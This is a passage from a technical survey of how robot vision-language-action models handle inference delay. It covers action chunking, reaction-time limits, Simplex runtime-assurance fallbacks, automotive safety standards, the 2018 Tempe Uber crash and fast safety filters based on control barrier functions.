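Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking with π0.5 on a two-armed robot that lit a candle with a match, plugged in a network cable, made a bed, folded laundry and put dishes in a sink. They ran 480 attempts across all the methods, with artificial delays of up to 200 milliseconds. Real-time chunking completed tasks at the same rate with or without the added delay, while the stop-and-wait robot slowed steadily as the delay grew. Real-time chunking was faster even after they subtracted the stop-and-wait robot's pauses, which suggests that it also made fewer mistakes.

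These tasks test how smoothly the robot moves more than how quickly it reacts. Shirts and dishes stay where they are until the robot moves them, so an image that is 300 milliseconds old still describes them well.

The method must also estimate how long the next run will take, because it decides beforehand how many movements to freeze. Black and colleagues use the longest of several recent runs. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026), which describes a family of models for robots, uses the average of the last ten, which many runs will exceed. If the estimate is too short, the robot switches chunks at a point where the two may differ, although the pull towards the old values softens the change. If the estimate is too long, the new chunk begins with movements copied from the old one, and the robot reacts later than it could. At 50 movements per second, an estimate of ten steps when the true delay is five adds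 a tenth of a second to its reaction time.

### Training with simulated delay

Real-time chunking needs extra computation in every refining pass, which lengthens the delay it is meant to hide. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025), Physical Intelligence moved this work into training, where the model receives the first few movements of a correct chunk and learns to produce the rest. The number of given movements varies at random between 0 and 10, which covers delays of up to 200 milliseconds at 50 movements per second. On the robot, the given movements are the ones it is already about to carry out.

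The average latency was 108 milliseconds, compared with 135 for the original method. In simulation, the trained model did better at delays of two steps or more. On a real robot that built cardboard boxes and made espresso, the two versions did about equally well. But developers have to choose the range of delays before training, so they need to know roughly how slow the model will be in use.

Training on given movements can also teach a model to ignore its cameras. Successive movements tend to be similar, so the model can do well in training by continuing the given ones. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), which presents a VLA from the electronics company Xiaomi, warns that this makes the robot less reactive. Xiaomi changed the model so that it can use the given movements only when generating the ones just after them, and has to rely on the images and the instruction for later ones.

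### Predicting where the robot will be

*VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model plan from where the robot will be when the new chunk starts. The movements the robot will make during a run are already known when the run begins, so VLASH adds them to the robot's present position and gives the model the result. If an arm is at 10 centimetres and has two movements of 1 centimetre left to make, the model plans from 12 centimetres.

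VLAs tend to rely on images and make little use of the robot's reported position. Tang and colleagues therefore train the model on examples that pair one image with positions and movements from several later moments. Since the image is the same each time, the model has to use the position to predict the right movements.

VLASH did well on fast tasks. With π0.5 on a laptop, a robot returned 11 of 20 table-tennis serves with VLASH and none with real-time chunking or stop-and-wait. In a game of hitting targets as they light up, it averaged 28.8 hits with VLASH, 11.0 with real-time chunking and 3.2 with stop-and-wait.

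VLASH predicts only the robot's own position. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the future surroundings remain unknown, and the model still receives the old image. If a person steps in front of the arm just after the camera takes that image, the model will start from the correct arm position but plan a path through the person. The predicted position will also be wrong if something blocks the arm on the way.

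### Which remedy works best?

Agouzoul tested the three methods under the same conditions, along with a fourth called A2C2. In A2C2, a small extra network looks at the newest image at every control step and adjusts the next movement of the chunk. One comparison used SmolVLA, a small VLA, on the 40 simulated tasks of LIBERO, a standard test in which a robot arm handles household objects. The table gives approximate success rates:

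| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Switch chunks without a remedy | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Simulated delay in training, up to 4 steps | 57% | 33% |
| Simulated delay in training, up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH, trained for up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

At 50 steps per second, a 20-step delay lasts 0.4 seconds, about as long as SmolVLA took to produce a chunk on an older graphics card. Real-time chunking was the best method without delay but lost most of its advantage at 20 steps. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) also reports that both forms of real-time chunking get much worse at high latency. These findings are compatible with the robot results of Black and colleagues, who used a stronger model and delays of at most about 16 steps.

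VLASH's score is probably higher than it would be on a real robot, because in this test it received the robot's true future position from recorded demonstrations, which no real robot has. Agouzoul treats the score as an upper limit. A2C2's lead is more informative, because it is the only one of the four that uses new images while the robot follows a chunk. Its extra network takes about 7 milliseconds per step. On a second set of simulated tasks with faster motion, A2C2 still solved more than 90% at a delay of 8 steps, while switching without a remedy solved fewer than 40%.

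The delay in these tests was also the same on every run, which Agouzoul notes is not true of real robots.

*Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster alternative to real-time chunking that doesn't require retraining the model. The method also pulls the start of the new chunk towards the old one, but calculates the correction directly from the difference between the two. The limit on how far they may differ tightens with each refining pass. With π0.5 on one graphics card, a run took 93 milliseconds instead of 150. In the setting with the most frequent switches, a humanoid robot sorting buttons on a moving conveyor belt succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts with this method, 23 with real-time chunking and 19 without a remedy. With the least frequent switches, the method's lead over real-time chunking shrank to one attempt.

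This barrier only keeps successive chunks consistent and has no information about people or obstacles. Its name could mislead, because control engineers also use barriers to keep machines out of dangerous states. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing the chunks to agree makes the robot less reactive when its surroundings change quickly. If the old chunk would have moved the robot into someone, a new chunk that resembles it could do the same.

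### Two-speed designs

In most of these methods, the whole model has to run again before the robot can use a new image. Two-speed designs split the work between a slow model, which interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast one, which moves the robot. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, NVIDIA's GR00T, Figure's Helix and DualVLN, the navigation system with a 2 Hz planner and a 30 Hz movement model, all work this way. AgileThinker applies the same idea to games.

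*Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the carmaker XPENG's robotics division with a slow part and a fast part, neither of which waits for the other. The slow part is a VLM that passes on its internal interpretation of the scene, called the context, without writing any text. The fast part runs at 20 Hz, each time combining the latest context with a new camera image, which it processes with its own small vision network.

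In simulation, Wang and colleagues enlarged the VLM from 0.8 to 8 billion weights. The robot's control rate fell from 9.7 to 4.1 Hz when it had to wait for the VLM on every run. With the two parts separated, the rate stayed at 20 Hz and success was 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points higher. A real humanoid using the separated version picked up and placed objects correctly in 23 of 24 attempts, compared with 16 of 24 for the version that waited.

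The fast model always works with a new image and an older context, which ordinary training never includes. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it on earlier contexts, up to the oldest they measured on the robot. This raised success by 3.2 to 7.2 points.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Acting While Understanding*, measured more directly how much old context reduces success. They divided an existing VLA, UniVLA, into an understanding part that refreshes its output three to five times a second and an action part that can run 35.6 times a second. The robot moved at 20 Hz. On LIBERO, the divided model succeeded in 93.8% of attempts, compared with 95.2% for the original. On two real robot arms, the divided model did better, succeeding in 56 of 60 attempts, compared with 47 for the original. Pauses don't lower the original's score in the simulator, so the drop of about 1.4 points on LIBERO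 mainly shows the effect of old context. On the real robots, the benefit of quicker control was larger than this effect.

That cost is small partly because the context was never very old. Yan and colleagues trained the action part for context up to about one second old. The control rates that Wang and colleagues report imply that even their largest VLM takes about 0.2 seconds per run. A model that reasons for 20 seconds would leave the fast part with context a hundred times as old as that. An instruction to clear the table would still be valid, but a description of where people are standing would be out of date. The design that Wang and colleagues call "latency-agnostic" keeps its control rate when the VLM is slow, but its context still gets older.

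### How late a robot can react

Smooth motion can hide a slow reaction. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, work out how long a robot takes to respond to a sudden event, such as a person stepping in. The best case is an event just before the model takes its image, when the response comes after one run. In the worst case, the event happens just after the image. The current run can't take it into account, so the robot has to wait for the next run to start and then to finish:

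worst-case reaction time = interval between starts + time per run

An event is equally likely at any moment between two starts, so the average reaction time is the time per run plus half the interval. For a model that takes 150 milliseconds per run and a robot that follows each chunk for 500 milliseconds, this gives:

| Method | Interval between starts | Average reaction | Worst-case reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
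| Stop and wait | 650 ms | 475 ms | 800 ms |
| Overlap, new run every 500 ms | 500 ms | 400 ms | 650 ms |
| Overlap, new run as soon as the last one ends | 150 ms | 225 ms | 300 ms |

If each chunk still covers 500 milliseconds of movement, overlap shortens the average reaction by only 75 milliseconds, half the time of one model run. Starting runs more often gives the larger gain, and it explains why Tang and colleagues can report that VLASH reacts up to 11.8 times as fast as stopping and waiting. On the fastest graphics card they tested, the worst case fell from 546 to 46 milliseconds, but for 500 of those 546 milliseconds the robot is following a chunk without new observations.

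A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers just over a metre in the 650 milliseconds before the robot begins to brake or turn away. Overlap is worse than stopping in one respect, which is how long the robot moves before reacting to the person. In the worst case, the stop-and-wait robot takes 800 milliseconds to react but stands still for 300 of them, so it moves for 500. The overlapping robot in the second row moves for all 650. For a robot arm that could hit someone, the time spent moving may matter more than the total delay.

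The formula also requires the longest possible run time, while Lu and colleagues treat run time as constant. If the next run takes 400 milliseconds instead of 150, the worst case in the second row rises to 900 milliseconds. Overlap does not limit the run time. The formula also assumes that the model recognizes the event in the first image that contains it.

Some methods shorten the two terms directly. Lu and colleagues have the model finish refining the first movement of a chunk in one pass, then send that movement to the robot while refining the rest. For one VLA on a modest graphics card, this cut the wait for the first movement from 400 to 129 milliseconds and the average reaction time from 600 to 229. But the part of the model that interprets the images still has to finish first, so the method would not shorten a chain of thought that comes before the movements.

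*React When You Need To* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shortens the interval between runs instead. A separate program compares the current scene with the last image the model used and starts a new run early if something has changed. In tests on real robots, this method succeeded in an average of 95% of attempts, 55 percentage points more than the best alternative. If the program detects a person at once, the robot doesn't have to wait for the next scheduled run, but it still has to wait for the model to finish.

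A two-speed design has two worst-case reaction times. In DASH, a fast run takes 50 milliseconds and a new one starts every 50, so the robot can react within 100 milliseconds to anything the fast model can handle alone, such as a slipping object. If the reaction depends on the slow model's understanding, it can take up to two slow runs plus two fast ones. With the largest VLM, that is about half a second. With a model that reasons for 20 seconds, it would be about 40 seconds, although the robot would keep moving smoothly at 20 Hz.

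What the fast model learned determines which events fall into the first group. It may steer around a person because its demonstrations included people, or it may keep reaching for the cup because it is still following the last context. These tests only counted completed tasks, and in most of them nobody entered the robot's path. Designers who need a guarantee have to get it from something other than the overlap, such as a safety filter after the action model.

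## What happens when no answer arrives in time

A designer who can't guarantee that a slow model will answer in time can still choose a default action for the machine to take if a timer runs out before the answer arrives. Engineers often use a watchdog timer, a hardware counter that the software has to reset at regular intervals. If the software crashes or gets stuck, the resets stop and the counter triggers the default. The driving coach that Prahlad and colleagues tested similarly had hard-coded rules to fall back on.

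Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting task. One program is fast, but nobody has managed to verify it. Another is slow but proven correct. The system runs the fast program with a timer. If it finishes in time and a quick check confirms that the list is in order, the system uses the result. Otherwise, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct no matter how badly the fast program behaves.

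Unlike a list, which stays the same while the second program works on it, a moving machine keeps getting closer to the obstacle. The timer in a control loop therefore has to run out early enough for the default action to take effect before the deadline.

### Holding still, carrying on and braking

Suppose a warehouse robot's camera shows a dark shape on the floor 3 metres ahead, and the robot's reasoning model needs 20 seconds to work out whether it is a shadow or a box. If the robot is parked, it can wait and lose only 20 seconds. If it is moving at 2 metres per second and keeps that speed, it reaches the shape after 1.5 seconds. If it brakes at once, it stops well short. The delay is the same in all three cases, but the robot risks a collision only if it keeps its speed while it waits.

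For other machines, carrying on is the safer default, as it was for the unstable system that Maggio and colleagues tested. With medical pumps, the safe default depends on the drug. Sha mentions a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine, which should default to giving no further dose. A pump that maintains a patient's blood pressure with a drug has to keep running.

Designers also have to specify which command "stop" sends to the hardware. A command for zero speed makes a wheeled robot brake, whereas a command for zero motor power may let it roll on.

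### The Simplex architecture

A program can quickly check whether a list is in order, but it usually can't check whether a steering command was the best choice. Sha's solution is the Simplex architecture, which the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes. It combines a capable controller that nobody has verified, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that switches between them. The decision module repeats these steps in every cycle:

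1. It takes the command that the untrusted controller proposes.
2. It predicts the state the machine would be in after carrying out that command.
3. If the trusted controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, it lets the command through.
4. If not, it gives control to the trusted controller.

The decision module can treat a missing answer the same way. It predicts the state the machine would reach if it continued as before for one more cycle, and switches to the trusted controller if that controller could no longer keep the machine safe from that state.

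Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary one uses the older Boeing 747's control rules, and engineers had understood those rules for decades. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the terms more exactly. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit. It is recoverable if the trusted controller, starting there, can keep the machine in admissible states from then on. A robot moving at 2 metres per second towards a wall half a metre away may be in an admissible state, because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable if the robot needs a metre to stop.

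### How the recoverable region sets the deadline

The warehouse robot brakes at 2 metres per second every second, and its brakes respond 0.2 seconds after the command. Its trusted controller does nothing but brake. At speed v, with brake delay b and deceleration a, a state is recoverable if the distance d to the nearest possible obstacle satisfies

d ≥ v × b + v²/2a

This is the stopping-distance rule for cars with the brake delay added. At 2 metres per second, the robot covers 0.4 metres during the delay and 1 metre while braking, so it needs 1.4 metres to stop. It can see 3 metres ahead, so it can travel 1.6 metres, which takes 0.8 seconds, before the brake command must go out. At 10 milliseconds per token, the reasoning model can generate 80 tokens in that time if nothing else uses any of it.

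The decision module runs only once per cycle, so it can't wait until the last moment to act. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture*, a common remedy is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin equal to the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the cycle length. If the module runs every 0.1 seconds, the margin is 0.2 metres and the model's time limit falls to 0.7 seconds.

The model has even less time if it has to approve every stretch of floor before the robot enters it. As with action chunks, the robot then has to rely on one image for two runs of the model. It must still have 1.4 of its 3 metres left when the second run ends, so each run can take at most 0.4 seconds.

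Slowing to 1 metre per second raises the time available for a single decision from 0.8 to 2.55 seconds. If the robot had to wait 20 seconds for an answer, it could move at only about 0.15 metres per second.

The robot can also start slowing down before it has to brake hard. If it begins to brake at half strength after 0.3 seconds, it still stops within 3 metres, and most late answers cause little delay. If an answer that the floor is clear arrives after 0.8 seconds, the robot has slowed only to 1.7 metres per second and can speed up again. If the answer arrives after 1.5 seconds, the robot is still moving at 1 metre per second.

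A robot can sometimes detect early that an answer won't arrive in time. Tsai describes a rule for busy servers that drops a request only if even the fastest possible run would miss the deadline. If the robot's model needs at least 0.3 seconds and hasn't started after 0.5, the robot can stop waiting and brake more gently, at 1.25 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². The rule doesn't catch every late answer, because a run that could have finished in time may still take too long.

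### Controllers that nobody has analysed

Simplex suits learned controllers because it works regardless of how the untrusted controller reached its command. The *Neural Simplex Architecture* of Phan and colleagues (2020) adds a way to return control to a neural network after the trusted controller has taken over. The system retrains the network on the situation in which it failed, and gives it back control once that is safe. This retraining is practical for small networks, but it would be hard to do during operation with a model with billions of weights.

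The original design also needs a trusted controller and a recoverable region that engineers have worked out beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) removes this requirement by checking plans while the machine runs. The system always stores a sequence of commands that keeps the machine safe both during the sequence and after it ends. For the warehouse robot, this could be "brake until stationary, then stay there". In each cycle, the backup controller proposes a sequence to follow the advanced controller's next command. If the decision module can confirm that the command and the proposed sequence are safe together, they become the new stored sequence. If not, the machine carries out the next command in the old one.

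The paper proves that the machine stays safe whatever either controller does, provided that it starts with a safe sequence and the decision module accepts only safe ones. A late answer is then harmless because the fallback is already in memory. But the theorem would also hold for a module that rejected everything, which would leave the robot permanently parked. A second theorem addresses usefulness by guaranteeing that the advanced controller keeps control as long as its commands are recoverable, but only if the backup controller and the decision module are both optimal. The module's check also has to finish within every cycle, so it needs a proven run time too.

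The time a slow model gets depends on how cautiously the engineers draw the recoverable region. If the warehouse robot brakes only half as hard with a full load, a designer who always assumes a full load has to set the timer to 0.3 seconds instead of 0.8. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) describes a method that does part of the analysis at design time, then builds a region to suit the situation while the machine runs. Its tests included a real machine controlled by a program trained by imitation.

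The opposite mistake, setting the timer too long, is dangerous. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change how a machine moves, so that the original design no longer works. If worn brakes halved the robot's deceleration and nobody noticed, a timer set to 0.8 seconds would let the robot hit the obstacle at 1.4 metres per second.

The fallback also has to keep running when the rest of the system fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that Simplex guarantees safety only if the trusted controller and the decision module run correctly in every cycle, so a crash of the operating system they share with the untrusted controller can remove that guarantee. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that runs both the trusted controller and the decision module on a separate chip. This separation matters for reasoning models because they can slow down other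 programs by competing for memory, even when nothing has crashed.

### Time limits for faults in cars and chemical plants

Car engineers work with a similar limit. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, defines a fault-tolerant time interval in its 2018 edition. This is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The car has to detect the fault and react to it within that interval:

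detection time + reaction time ≤ fault-tolerant time interval

Suppose a faulty steering motor could push a car out of its lane after 100 milliseconds. A monitor takes a reading every 20 milliseconds and reacts only after three bad ones in a row, so that a stray signal doesn't trigger it. Detection then takes up to 60 milliseconds, which leaves 40 to switch the motor off. Each additional reading required would make false alarms rarer but take another 20 milliseconds.

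A timer detects when the model's answer is late. The warehouse robot would reach the obstacle after 1.5 seconds, but it has to be braking after 1 second to stop in time. The designer therefore has to count back from the 1-second limit, not from the collision, when setting the timer. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, which leaves 0.8 seconds for the timer.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and a model that is slow because a scene is difficult has arguably not malfunctioned. ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. The timer is useful in both cases because it doesn't depend on why the answer is missing.

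In industrial plants, the corresponding limit is the process safety time, the time from a failure to the hazardous event if the safety system doesn't act. It is often much longer than in a car. Suppose a chemical reactor loses its cooling and warms by 3 degrees a minute, and the reaction becomes uncontrollable 30 degrees above normal. The process safety time is 10 minutes. If an alarm goes off after 12 degrees and an emergency valve needs one minute to work, that leaves 5 minutes to decide what to do. A model could reason about the cause for a minute and operators would still have time to act on its advice, as long as the valve opens by itself if nobody intervenes.

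### Minimal-risk manoeuvres

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires driverless vehicles to default to a minimal-risk manoeuvre when a failure prevents the system from driving or when the vehicle reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for. The manoeuvre stops the vehicle "in the safest possible place", taking account of traffic and the road. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe.

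As on the earlier wet road, a car braking at that rate from 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop, so the manoeuvre is too gentle to prevent a collision if the model is late in recognizing an obstacle 50 metres away. The regulation covers sudden obstacles separately, by requiring automatic emergency braking or steering. A manufacturer needs both, and the gentler manoeuvre takes more computation because the car may have to change lanes and cross a cycle path to reach a safe place to stop. The system can't do this if the late model was the only part that could interpret the scene.

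*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left the definition of the manoeuvre unchanged. It removed the time scales from other definitions, which had said that braking and lane-keeping work within milliseconds and that decisions such as overtaking take seconds. For automated valet parking, the amendment caps the speed at 30 kilometres per hour, from which a car braking at the same gentle rate stops in under 9 metres.

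UN Regulation 157, an older rule for systems that keep a car in its lane, combines a timer with a default action for when a human driver is slow to respond. According to the text reproduced by MarkLines, the system must be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond properly to a request to take over. It must give the driver at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop the car, except in emergencies such as a severe failure.

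The first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles were adopted on 24 June 2026 and take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and must monitor them after sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)* replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new phrase is a weaker claim about safety, which seems more accurate for a car that has stopped in traffic.

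### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main source is a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It gives this sequence of events:

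| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 19.8 m/s | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | about 20 m/s | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, with no predicted path in front of the car |
| 1.5 | 19.6 m/s | The software places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
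| 1.2 | 19.3 m/s | Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 18.1 m/s | The wait ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 17.4 m/s | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

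Uber's engineers had deliberately built in the one-second wait, which they called action suppression. It applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very sudden change in braking. The engineers worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The wait gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the wait began. If the car still could not avoid the collision within the braking limits after the wait, the software did not brake hard just to soften the impact.

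The system therefore relied by default on the operator, but its alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped by braking about 2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television programme. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

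Without the wait, the car might barely have stopped in time, but only if it had braked harder than its software allowed and the brakes had responded without delay. The recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from the point of impact when the wait began. At the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it needed almost 27 metres to stop, so it was already outside the recoverable region defined by that limit. The police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in just under 21 metres.

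The car also limited how suddenly its braking could change, so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking. Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little, because the car would still have hit the woman at about 15 metres per second.

Gentler braking in response to the uncertainty could have done more. When the car was 3.9 seconds from impact, it was about 74 metres away, and braking at 2.7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. At that moment, the software had detected an object in the next lane but kept reclassifying it. A rule that slowed the car whenever this happened would have caused many unnecessary slowdowns, but each would have been far milder than an emergency stop.

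The car had a second fallback, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no way to choose between commands from two systems. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. With its system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, but track tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, also found that the system avoided the crash or greatly reduced the speed of impact.

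Uber later removed the wait, allowed hard braking to soften a collision, and kept Volvo's system on. It reported no increase in false alarms. This is only weak evidence that the original worry was misplaced, because by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop.

### Machines that cannot stop

An aircraft can't safely stop in the air, but it can have a safe way to keep moving. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that prevents fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its trusted controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up. If an aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second and the manoeuvre needs 300 metres of height, then at 500 metres above the ground the pilot or model has 2 seconds left before the controller must act. Afterwards, the aircraft can fly level for as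 long as its fuel lasts, which gives a slow model plenty of time.

A walking robot in mid-step can't freeze either. Its fallback has to finish the step and put a foot where it will bring the body to rest. Researchers on walking robots call this place the capture point. In the simplest model, it lies ahead of the body's centre of mass by

v / √(g/h)

where v is the forward speed, g the acceleration of gravity and h the height of the centre of mass. At a height of 1 metre and a speed of 0.5 metres per second, the foot has to land 16 centimetres ahead. At 1.5 metres per second, it has to land almost half a metre ahead, which may be out of reach in one step. The recoverable region then consists of the states from which the robot can come to rest in one or a few steps. A slow model can choose where the robot walks, but the controller that catches a fall has to run on its own.

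Some machines, such as the X-29 at low speed, have too small a range of recoverable states to wait for a late answer, so the designer has to keep slow models out of that part of the control loop.

### Stops that cause collisions

Braking can also cause a crash. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test vehicles were involved in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, not counting the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many followed unexpected braking, and some of the test vehicles may have been waiting in traffic. But rear-end crashes were already common, and braking hard by default whenever an answer is late would probably add to the risk.

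The search for a safe place to stop can do harm too. In October 2023 in San Francisco, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres while pulling over. Investigators found that its software had mistaken the collision for an impact from the side. Standing still would have been the better default, but to choose it, the system would have had to detect that someone was under the car. The EU regulation also requires a vehicle to aim for a minimal-risk manoeuvre after an accident, and a system following that rule could cause the same kind of harm.

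Regulators may not hear about every harmful stop. *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), a comment by the engineering society SAE on the draft global rules, says the draft required manufacturers to report when a vehicle failed to reach its stopped state. The draft did not require them to report a stop in an unsafe place or conflicts with other road users during the stop.

### Fallbacks that people switch off

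A fallback doesn't protect anyone if its users disable it. Suppose 50 warehouse robots each ask their model a question every 10 seconds, and 5% of the answers miss a 0.8-second deadline. Each robot then makes an unnecessary stop about every 3 minutes, and across the building a robot stops every 4 seconds on average. A manager under pressure might extend the deadline to 1.5 seconds. The robots would stop less often, but a robot that waited the full 1.5 seconds would send the brake command just as it hit the obstacle.

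The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its aims in this order: do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. The system therefore acts as late as it can, so that it rarely interferes with a pilot who is already pulling up. Waiting that long is reasonable because the manoeuvre and the aircraft's performance are well understood. Uber's one-second wait had the same purpose, but it began when too little time was left.

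Slowing the warehouse robots to 1 metre per second is a safer change, and gives the model 2.55 seconds to answer. If only one answer in a thousand took longer, each robot would stop unnecessarily about once every three hours.

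## Reasoning-based safety checks in robots

A warehouse robot can use just its speed and its distance from a box to decide whether to brake. Other hazards depend on what the objects in view mean. A robot that steers around a wet-floor sign may still drive onto the wet tiles beside it. A robot can hand a kitchen knife to an adult who is cooking, but should not hand it to a child. No fixed minimum distance separates the safe case from the dangerous one, so the safety check has to take the situation into account.

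A deliberative safety check uses a model to reason about the situation, so it can be as slow as the model. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn that a safety measure can add so much delay that a correct decision no longer helps. For example, if a robot hands a knife to a child after two seconds and the check takes four, the child is already holding the knife when the warning arrives. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) list the conflict between real-time limits and thorough semantic checks among the field's open problems.

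Many designs therefore use a model to decide what the robot must avoid and a safety filter, a fast check on each command, to make sure the robot avoids it.

### Control barrier functions

Many of these filters use a control barrier function, written h(x), which gives each state x of the robot a safety margin. The margin is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. For a robot on wheels, h can simply be the distance in metres to the nearest forbidden area. The filter allows a command only if

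rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant. In words, the margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to how much of it is left. The rate depends on the command u, so the full condition is

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

Here f describes how the robot moves without a command, g describes the effect of the command, and ∇h points in the direction in which the margin grows fastest. If the planner's command u₀ breaks the condition, the filter looks for the closest command that satisfies it:

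minimize ‖u − u₀‖², subject to the condition above

This is a small optimization problem of a standard type, which a computer can usually solve in milliseconds.

Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, set α to 0.25 per second for a robot that takes velocity commands. The robot may then approach a forbidden area at no more than a quarter of its distance per second, which is 1 metre per second at 4 metres and 0.25 at 1 metre. If the robot is 2 metres away and its planner commands 0.8 metres per second towards the area and 0.3 sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the area to 0.5 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. In the Simplex architecture, by contrast, a second controller would take over completely.

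A robot that starts in a safe state and always satisfies the condition stays safe, because the margin can shrink but never reaches zero. A margin of 2 metres is still at least 0.74 metres after four seconds. This guarantee holds only if h describes the real hazards, the robot moves as the equations predict, and some permitted command exists. The last requirement is easy to meet for a wheeled robot, which can always stop, but harder for an arm with an object approaching it, because holding still does not prevent contact.

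A person or a separate system has to decide which areas are forbidden and supply the barrier function h accordingly. This step can be slow when it requires reasoning about the scene.

### Filters that fit into the control loop

In the LIBERO simulations, the robot arm receives 20 commands per second, so a filter has 50 milliseconds for each one. The KNOWS filter, introduced by Park, Zhang and colleagues in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), meets this limit by reusing work the robot's VLA has already done. As a VLA processes an image, internal components called attention heads give more weight to some parts of the image than to others. Park and colleagues found one head that reliably points to the object the robot is about to handle, and reading it takes 0.8 milliseconds. KNOWS treats every other movable object as an obstacle and updates its position at every step.

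They compared it with a filter that receives the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updates it. The table gives the share of runs with a collision, averaged over four groups of tasks:

| Obstacle | No filter | Position fixed at the start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still, close to the target | 88% | 18% | 24% |
| Still, in the robot's path | 77% | 24% | 31% |
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

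When obstacles stay still, the fixed position works slightly better, partly because it is exact, while KNOWS has to estimate positions from camera images. Once the obstacle moves, the fixed position is almost useless.

With KNOWS, the robot still hits something in about a quarter of the runs. KNOWS protects only the gripper, so the elbow can knock things over, and it can misjudge an object's shape or lose track of one hidden behind another. It also does not account for what objects mean. It would steer the gripper around a wet-floor sign just as it would a milk carton, and it would not stop the robot from picking up a knife for a child, because it never treats the target as an obstacle.

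Averaged over 200 steps, the filter takes 49.3 milliseconds per step, just under the 50-millisecond limit. That includes 19.3 milliseconds to find the objects in the image and 11.4 to solve the optimization. If the time varied with a standard deviation of just 1 millisecond, about one step in four would exceed the limit. The total leaves out the VLA, which takes 243 milliseconds to produce each action chunk of eight movements. Eight movements last 400 milliseconds, so the robot can keep its pace only if the VLA and the filter run at the same time, which Park and colleagues' two large graphics cards would allow.

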